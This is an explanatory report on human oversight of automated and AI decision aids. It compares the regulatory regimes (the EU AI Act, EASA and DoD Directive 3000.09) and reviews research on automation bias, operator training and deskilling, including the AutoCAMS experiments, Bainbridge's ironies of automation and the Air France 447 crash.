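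In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI rules. The proposal gives technical guidance on making Level 1 and Level 2 systems trustworthy, and covers human factors and ethics as well as engineering, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this generic framework to the rules for each area of aviation. A proposal does not bind an airline until the authorities adopt it.

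EASA's 2024 concept paper is more specific about training than the AI Act. EASA asks applicants to identify the new skills that users will need and close any gaps in their training. It also asks them to assess whether users will lose existing skills, and to counter that risk with training. Bainbridge warned of this loss of skills, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act mentions.

### Weapons

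The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the policy requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each shot.

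The directive is more detailed about operators' understanding. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. According to the text in ETO's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the system must also give transparent feedback on its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The officer in the F/A-18 case needed this kind of information because he did not know that his units were in automatic mode.

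The armed services must also establish training and doctrine for these weapons, and review both periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's abilities and limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some defensive systems that operators supervise, including those that protect bases from sudden or massed attack. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft, would probably be exempt in automatic mode, but the rules on interfaces and training would still apply.

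The 2023 text may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late that month, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

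In 2021 the Pentagon also issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which is softer guidance than the directive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Most had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

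### The three regimes compared

| Regime | The system | The operator | The organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028) | Lets people monitor, interpret, override and safely stop it | Has the necessary competence, training and authority | Assigns and supports overseers, monitors use, keeps logs for six months, suspends risky systems; supports AI literacy (already in force) |
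| EASA (proposal and guidance) | Meets guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Learns new skills and keeps old ones | Identifies training gaps and the risk of lost skills |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text, update ordered) | Has an understandable interface, status feedback and clear on/off procedures | Uses appropriate care; follows the law of war and rules of engagement | Sets and reviews training and doctrine; holds senior reviews, with exceptions |

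### Which demands can be tested

An inspector can check some of these requirements directly. She can press the stop button, ask for the last six months of logs, or find out whether two people confirmed a biometric match. She can also watch an operator switch a weapon's automatic functions on and off.

Other demands become testable once someone chooses a task and a pass mark. A provider could test whether overseers can "correctly interpret" an output by showing 50 outputs to trained operators and counting the misreadings. The same method would work for the directive's "readily understandable" interface, and a provider could test whether people notice anomalies by planting known faults in a simulator. But neither the Act nor the directive sets a pass mark, so if operators caught 70% of the planted faults, the provider could not tell from either text whether that was enough.

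"Appropriate levels of human judgment", "appropriate care" and "necessary competence" only name goals, at least until someone defines them for a particular job. A requirement that operators be aware of automation bias is hardly better, because a questionnaire could show that an operator has heard of the bias but not that she checks the machine more carefully as a result. Compliance with the literacy duty is easy to check, but the duty requires little, since an employer can point to almost any relevant course and doesn't have to show that anyone learned from it.

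The AI Act requires some of the advance proof that Green wanted. Providers must assess a high-risk system before they sell it, and Article 9 requires them to test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand. But providers choose the measures, and the article doesn't require a human overseer to take part in the test. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside body. The unfinished technical standards could close much of this gap by requiring a trial with trained operators and a minimum rate of detected faults.

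## Why do trained operators accept wrong recommendations?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have planted faults in simulators and counted how many the participants caught. In most of these trials, they also tried to find out why participants missed the rest.

### Flying with and without an assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with a computer assistant and people who flew it without one. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

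Half the students had an assistant that announced events on the screen and displayed what to do. It was right in 88 cases. In six cases it displayed nothing, although the map or the gauges showed that a response was needed, and in another six it displayed an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the assistant was not completely reliable, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

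Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated assistant missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the assistant also followed about 65% of its six wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

The assistant still helped on balance. Students who had it averaged about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with about 84 for those without it. Students with the assistant gave 11 more correct responses on events it handled properly, about two fewer where it was silent and, as the totals imply, about four fewer where it was wrong. Following the assistant usually helped, which probably makes the habit harder to break.

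On average, the students underestimated the assistant, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The gauges on the same screen were perfectly accurate, so that guess gave the students good reason to check them.

Skitka offered Aviation Today several explanations. People take mental shortcuts, and they defer to authority, including that of a machine they think is smarter than they are. They also work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat a computer as a member of the group. Students who felt the assistant had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map did make more errors of both kinds. But the simulator did not record where students looked, so Skitka and her colleagues could not tell which students never checked and which checked but deferred anyway.

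Wrong automated advice has misled professional pilots as well as these students, who had practised for only ten minutes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. In other simulated flights, described by Aviation Today, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

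When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked airline pilots to explain their decisions after simulated flights, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An operator's own account is therefore poor evidence of what she checked, so researchers needed a simulator that kept a record.

### AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the version they used in Berlin. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then lights up and a clock starts. The operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred, choose the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected part by hand for the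 60 seconds the repair takes. If she chooses the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and she must keep controlling the system until she finds the right one. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

A decision aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. The readings are otherwise hidden, so the software can log every check.

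Each fault has its own symptoms, so researchers can compare what an operator checked with what she needed to check to confirm the diagnosis. The simplest diagnoses take two readings, and others take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two trial adjustments to the system, because two faults look alike until she sees how the system responds.

The participants in Berlin were engineering students, not professional operators, but they spent hours learning the system and had to pass a test on it before the experiment began.

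### Eighteen people who followed a false diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups of 14. Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each block. One group diagnosed and managed all the faults by hand. The other three did so in the first and last blocks but used AFIRA in the middle three. The weakest version of AFIRA displayed only a diagnosis. A stronger one also listed what to do, and the strongest carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. AFIRA was always right in the practice runs, but the researchers warned the students that it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before acting.

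Students with AFIRA correctly diagnosed almost all of the 18 ordinary faults, compared with 91% in the manual group, and their workload fell. Those with the strongest version took an average of 21 seconds to send the right repair order, while the other two AFIRA groups took 28. All three versions displayed the same diagnoses, so students with the strongest one apparently accepted them faster.

A seventh fault occurred at the end of the fourth block, and AFIRA displayed a false diagnosis for it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students in the manual group diagnosed it correctly. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the false diagnosis, including six with the weakest version, seven with the middle one and five with the strongest. A stronger aid therefore didn't seem to produce more errors, although groups of 14 are large enough to reveal only a large difference.

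The log shows that 11 of these 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a lack of checking can't explain why they accepted it. The other seven had not opened all of them.

While AFIRA was right, the students who caught the error spent about as long on each reading as the others. When it was wrong, they slowed down and studied the readings that didn't fit, while the students who followed the false diagnosis went on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it had looked at the readings without taking them in, but someone who noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it might have shown the same timing.

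In the last block the researchers removed AFIRA to test whether the students could still manage alone. The students diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. But those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse than before at keeping the oxygen in range, while those who had done the repairs themselves had improved considerably. The effect was weak and appeared after only two hours with the aid. Manzey and colleagues note that a short experiment may understate what happens over months or years. The result suggests that people lose skill mainly in the steps the machine performs for them. A satellite controller who still checks orbit predictions but never plans a manoeuvre might get worse at planning while staying good at checking.

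### What one earlier failure changed

The second experiment used 88 engineering students and only the strongest version of AFIRA. AFIRA gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical false one, and for half the students it had also been wrong once at the very start of the session. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each of the four groups followed the false diagnosis at the end.

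| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen AFIRA fail followed the false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant, but only 11 students made the error. How long AFIRA had worked reliably had no detectable effect. Among students who had not seen a failure, fewer made the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, which is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

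The two groups with the longer sessions also rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale. In the group that saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the false diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. In the group that saw AFIRA fail at the start, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure.

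Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Neither figure changed significantly from block to block, so the students who had seen the failure kept checking carefully even as their trust returned. A manager who measured only their trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

### Three routes to a commission error

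The simulator stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The student then answered a questionnaire about what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings were related. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) explain in *Misuse of automation*, the first report of this experiment, how they combined the answers with the log to sort the 11 errors.

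- *Incomplete checking* (six students). The log showed that they had not opened all the necessary readings.
- *Discounting contrary evidence* (one student). He had opened everything, could report that the readings contradicted AFIRA, and accepted its diagnosis anyway. He could not give a clear reason.
- *Looking without taking in what is seen* (four students). They had opened everything but could not report correctly what it showed.

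Three of those last four reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the false diagnosis implied, but it was much too low. All but four of the 77 students who caught the error could recall every reading they had checked.

This is good evidence that people can go through the steps of a check without taking in what they see, but the students answered the questionnaire after making their decision. A student might have noticed the low flow, accepted AFIRA's diagnosis for some other reason, and later misremembered the flow as one that fitted it, much as the airline pilots remembered cues that had not been there. The log and the answers would be the same. Manzey and colleagues cite some support from an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the display of the automation's mode and still got the mode wrong.

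A rule requiring operators to open every reading could have prevented at most six of the 11 errors. The other five students would have complied and still accepted the false diagnosis, and an auditor checking their logs would have found nothing wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two types. In weak bias, operators follow the machine without consulting the evidence against it, while in strong bias they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The researchers regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as an unjustified surrender of the operator's own judgement. The four students who looked without taking anything in don't fit either type well, because they consulted the evidence but apparently never knew that it contradicted the machine. If such errors are common, deciding who is to blame will often be of little help in preventing them.

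Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that an error counts as automation bias only if contradictory evidence was available to the operator. They give the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias, but the crew that shot down the Tornado mainly lacked information, and checking the display more carefully would not have supplied it.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain how an operator's checking changes over time by two feedback loops that run at once.

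One feedback loop starts when the aid gives a correct recommendation. The operator then trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the aid was right, nothing bad happens when she checks less, which encourages her to check even less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can go on without a penalty.

The other loop starts when the aid gives a wrong recommendation and the operator finds out. Her trust falls and she checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success, and the trust ratings clearly showed this.

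The evidence that operators check less after a run of correct recommendations is weaker. Students' trust in AFIRA rose while it was right, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly over time in either experiment, and they made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. A few hours may be too short for the effect to appear, and averages may also hide it. In another AutoCAMS experiment, seven of the 16 students who received a false diagnosis during the day followed it. Those seven had checked less as the session went on, and by the time of the false diagnosis they opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings. The other nine had stayed careful and opened them all.

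The early failure came before students had any chance to grow careless, so the experiment shows that it kept their checking high, but not whether a failure restores checking that has already lapsed. The final false diagnosis might have restored it, but the simulation ended there, so its effect on later checking couldn't be measured.

A failure can also turn overreliance into underreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even though it performs better than they do.

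### What makes the problem worse or better

*Competing tasks.* Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Both simulators described above gave people competing tasks. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Relieving the satellite controller of other duties should therefore help her monitor the program, but it won't necessarily stop her from accepting bad advice.

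Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong suggestions from a computer reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the wrong suggestions, but in the study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

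Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and they did worst with the one that recommended a response. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares a higher degree of automation to a taller tree, which falls harder.

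The first AutoCAMS experiment only partly fits the comparison. Students with the strongest version of AFIRA benefited most, and they skipped more of the hardest checks, mostly by leaving out the trial adjustments. But they were no more likely to follow the false diagnosis. All three versions named a single fault. Perhaps a confident diagnosis is enough to cause the error, whether or not the aid also carries out the repair.

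Sleep-deprived people relied on the machine less in an AutoCAMS study, although one would expect them to rely on it more. Researchers tested 32 engineering students once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night the students took an average of 22.7 seconds to send a repair order, compared with 19.6 by day, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings instead of 92%. Each student received one false diagnosis. Seven of the 16 who received it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

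The researchers think that the sleepy students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate. This took more effort, and they responded more slowly to the icon. Once AFIRA was no longer available, students who had used its strongest version had more trouble managing without it at night than by day. These were volunteers on a single unusual night, so the result may not hold for a controller in her third week of night shifts. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the most tired operators are the most likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

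In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a perfect decision aid in a process-control simulator. The aid then failed without warning, disappearing for one group and giving wrong advice to another. People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice harmed accuracy much more. When an aid disappears, the operator knows that she has to do the work herself. Wickens and colleagues suggest that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low.

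Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempts to create accountability had no significant effect on performance. Employers may therefore be unable to create this attitude by declaring someone responsible.

### When it makes sense to check less

Checking a reliable aid less can be sensible, so researchers can't treat every decline in checking as complacency. They need a standard for how much checking the task requires.

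For each fault, Manzey and colleagues listed the readings that were necessary to confirm the diagnosis and those that were only useful. Over the three blocks of the first experiment, students opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening nearly all of the necessary ones. The researchers called this optimisation because the students had learned to check efficiently. Counting only clicks would have made this look like falling vigilance.

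The standard defines a complete check, but not when one is worth making. Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and a wrong repair wastes two minutes. AFIRA misdiagnosed one of the 19 faults in the first experiment, so checking every diagnosis would take a student 15 seconds per fault and save her an average of about six, even if she always caught the error. She would do better not to check at all if only time mattered, but she should check every time if a wrong repair could suffocate a crew. Whether an operator is complacent therefore depends on how much harm an error could do as well as how often the aid fails, and accepting one wrong diagnosis does not prove that she was checking too little.

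Looking without taking anything in is not worthwhile at any failure rate, because the operator spends time and gets no protection.

### Can training prevent it?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some evidence against this strong claim already existed.

Skitka's report describes a second experiment with the same flight simulator, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which said they *could* check the assistant against the gauges and the map. Others were told they *must* check it. A third group also learned about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half the students, the assistant displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction it gave.

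Neither the prompt nor a second person made a difference. Students with the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to check followed 3.31, which Skitka did not count as an improvement, and those who had learned about the bias followed 2.59. But the students who had learned about the bias missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article, where training reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions) but not omission errors (missing unannounced events). One possible reason is that people can become suspicious of a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing.

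This experiment contradicts the claim if it means that training does no good, but not if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim also covers very different kinds of teaching. Every student who used AFIRA in the two Berlin experiments had been told that it could be wrong and that they should check it. Even so, 43% of those in the first experiment followed the false diagnosis, as did 20% of those in the second who had never seen AFIRA fail. Fewer than 5% of students who had seen it fail once did so. A 2008 training study by Elin Bahner and colleagues had already found that people check an aid more thoroughly if it has failed during their practice.

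## What kind of practice prepares operators for machine failures?

Operators can practise for a machine's failures in two ways. In failure-exposure training, they use a decision aid that sometimes goes wrong and learn to catch its errors. In manual practice, they do the job without the aid, so they can still do it when the aid fails. Researchers have tested failure-exposure training in a few small laboratory experiments. The evidence on manual practice comes mostly from working pilots and doctors, and includes a closely studied aviation accident.

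### Practising with an aid that fails

The Berlin laboratory that ran the AutoCAMS experiments also tested failure-exposure training in the same simulated life-support system. The system's decision aid, AFIRA, could fail by raising no alarm when a part broke or by naming the wrong fault.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an early experiment with 24 participants. Some met false diagnoses while learning to use the diagnostic aid AFIRA, and the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the system's readings no more often than the others while AFIRA was silent. The researchers noticed the second result only when they explored the data afterwards, so they designed a new experiment to test it, in which AFIRA missed faults during the practice runs.

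Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with AFIRA for an hour and then worked with it for 100 minutes. Everyone was told that AFIRA could fail and that they should check it. During practice, AFIRA handled all ten faults correctly for half the students but missed two for the other half. The experimenter asked this second group to write down every fault they noticed, and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

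The test contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and the thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly. The researchers counted a fault that AFIRA missed as overlooked by the student if the student had not reacted before a reading, such as the oxygen level, went beyond the outer limit of its target range.

| | Students who only heard a warning | Students who practised with missed faults |
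|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The warning alone did little good, since most of the students who heard it still overlooked the first fault the automation missed. They did almost as well as the others on the second, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Operators seem to learn as much from a failure at work as from one in training, but in a real spacecraft that first failure might have left the crew without oxygen.

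Practice with missed faults did not help students reject AFIRA's false diagnosis. On average, both groups opened only 60% of the readings needed to confirm AFIRA's diagnoses. The students who eventually rejected the false one had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading that could have shown them it was wrong.

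### Why the protection is specific

Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees learn which function of the aid is unreliable but do not come to doubt the whole aid. A student who has seen the alarm fail has a reason to watch the gauges when the alarm is silent, but no new reason to doubt the aid's diagnoses.

The two kinds of failure also call for different skills. An operator has to keep scanning the whole system while nothing seems wrong to catch a missed fault, whereas catching a false diagnosis means comparing a few specific readings with the diagnosis, usually in a hurry. Students who failed to catch one kind of failure were no more likely than other students to miss the second kind.

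Operators who lose trust only in the function they have seen fail show what Lee and See call high functional specificity. This helps if only the alarm is unreliable. If the aid has two weaknesses and the trainer demonstrates only one, operators may keep trusting the function with the other weakness. Trainers also can't count on specificity, because Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others.

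These results help explain why one early failure prepared operators so well in the Berlin group's 2012 experiment, where AFIRA made the same kind of error early and late. They also narrow the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Instructions did fail in the 2008 experiment. Practice sharply reduced errors, but only those of the kind students had practised.

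A later experiment, also in a simulated process-control system, tested whether such effects last for a week. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed one, as we would expect if practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. Overall, false diagnoses misled people much more often than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test.

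All this evidence comes from very few people. The percentages for the first missed fault in the 2008 experiment imply that eight of the ten students who only heard a warning overlooked that fault, compared with two of the 11 who practised with failures. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97% for the first group and from about 2% to 52% for the second. The students who practised with failures also got feedback on the faults they had missed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of the feedback.

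The longest gap between training and test in these experiments was a week. A plant operator might see thousands of correct alarms between refresher courses, and testing engineering students on the day of their training can't show how well it would still protect her by then.

### A schedule for a fault-diagnosis aid

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. Trainers must therefore first list those failures. In *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (2024), Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, so that trainers can build scenarios from them. They propose adding the familiar distinction between skill (practised movements), rules (known procedures) and knowledge (reasoning from an understanding of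 the system).

Suppose a chemical plant is training its operators to use an aid that detects faults, identifies the cause and recommends a repair. The aid can miss a fault, raise a false alarm, identify the wrong cause, or identify the right cause and recommend the wrong repair.

| Session | Conditions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, four hours | No aid | 12 faults to find, diagnose and repair by hand |
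| Day 2, three hours | With the aid | 12 that the aid handles correctly, and two failures of each type |
| Day 9, two hours | With the aid, as a test | 16 that the aid handles correctly, and one failure of each type |
| Every three months, two hours | Half an hour without the aid, the rest with it | Ten that the aid handles correctly, and one or two failures that the operator has not met recently |

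Nobody has tested this exact schedule, and the three-month interval is a guess. Operators begin without the aid because they can't catch a false diagnosis unless they know how to make a correct one.

On the second day, the instructor stops the simulator after each failure and shows the trainee what the aid displayed, which readings contradicted it and which of those she opened. Without this feedback, a trainee who follows a false diagnosis may count it as another success for the aid. The instructor should also ask her what each reading shows, because some of the students in Berlin opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

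The second day also carries a risk, since eight failures in 20 events could convince trainees that the aid is useless. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Trainers can reduce this risk by keeping the extra failures in the simulator, telling trainees how often the real aid fails, and marking them down for rejecting good advice as well as following bad advice.

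A trainer who counts only the failures that operators correct can't tell whether their checks reduce errors overall. Suppose 30 operators take the test on day 9. Together they face 120 failures and correct 80 (two-thirds). They also face 480 events that the aid handles correctly, and wrongly override it in 12 (2.5%). If the real aid is wrong 5% of the time and the operators behave at work as they did in the test, their checks will reduce the error rate from 5% to about 4%. If they instead wrongly override the aid in 24 of the 480 events, the error rate will rise to about 6.4%, even though they correct the same number of failures.

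(Operators probably won't behave at work exactly as they did in the test. Failures are four times as common in the test, and everyone knows it is a test.)

### What people forget when the machine does the work

Bainbridge's paper is better known for its argument about skill. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave her the tasks they don't know how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. She no longer practices running the process, yet she has to run it when something has gone wrong and it needs more skill than usual.

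Without practice, operators first lose the finer points of manual control, such as timing and how large an adjustment to make. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge pointed out that years of watching a screen may make an experienced operator inexperienced again, and that the operator's clumsy corrections then make it harder to tell whether the problem is in the plant or in how the operator is controlling it.

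Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they often use. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching would not replace practice, since people who learn theory without using it understand little of it and remember less. The first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would never acquire those skills.

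Finally, the operator who takes over lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to intervene within a minute has no time for that, however well trained she is. Requiring her to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

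In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's main remedy was for operators to control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If they couldn't do that, they should practise on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To learn to recognise faults that develop gradually, they need one that shows the process changing over time. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general problem-solving strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room "to provide intelligence".

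Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. That argument is hard to make to a manager who bought the system to save money. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her paper with predicting problems with automation that later contributed to incidents and accidents.

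Tests suggest that some flying skills fade much more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. A monthly session of hand-flying in clear weather would therefore mainly exercise the skill that pilots were least likely to have lost.

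### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In medicine, the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen in real time. The clinics judged the examinations by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

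*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. In the three months before, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, when they used AI for only some patients, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

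Unaided detection fell after the clinics introduced AI, but the study doesn't establish that using AI caused the fall. It compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without AI. If the AI didn't lower detection while it was in use, something else, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients, probably lowered it both with and without AI.

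Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to do something they had done 2,000 times. Doctors who are used to a machine pointing out growths might search less actively when it is off, a habit that a reminder or a week without AI might reverse. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how they perform on examinations without it. The clinics could also keep a regular share of examinations unaided and track each doctor's detection rate, which would provide the practice Bainbridge wanted and a warning if skill declined.

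### Air France 447

Doing the right exercise recently does not always prepare operators for a failure. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what happened.

The captain had gone to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight computers also changed to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

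The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds at the start. The copilot at the controls raised the aircraft's nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the problem began.

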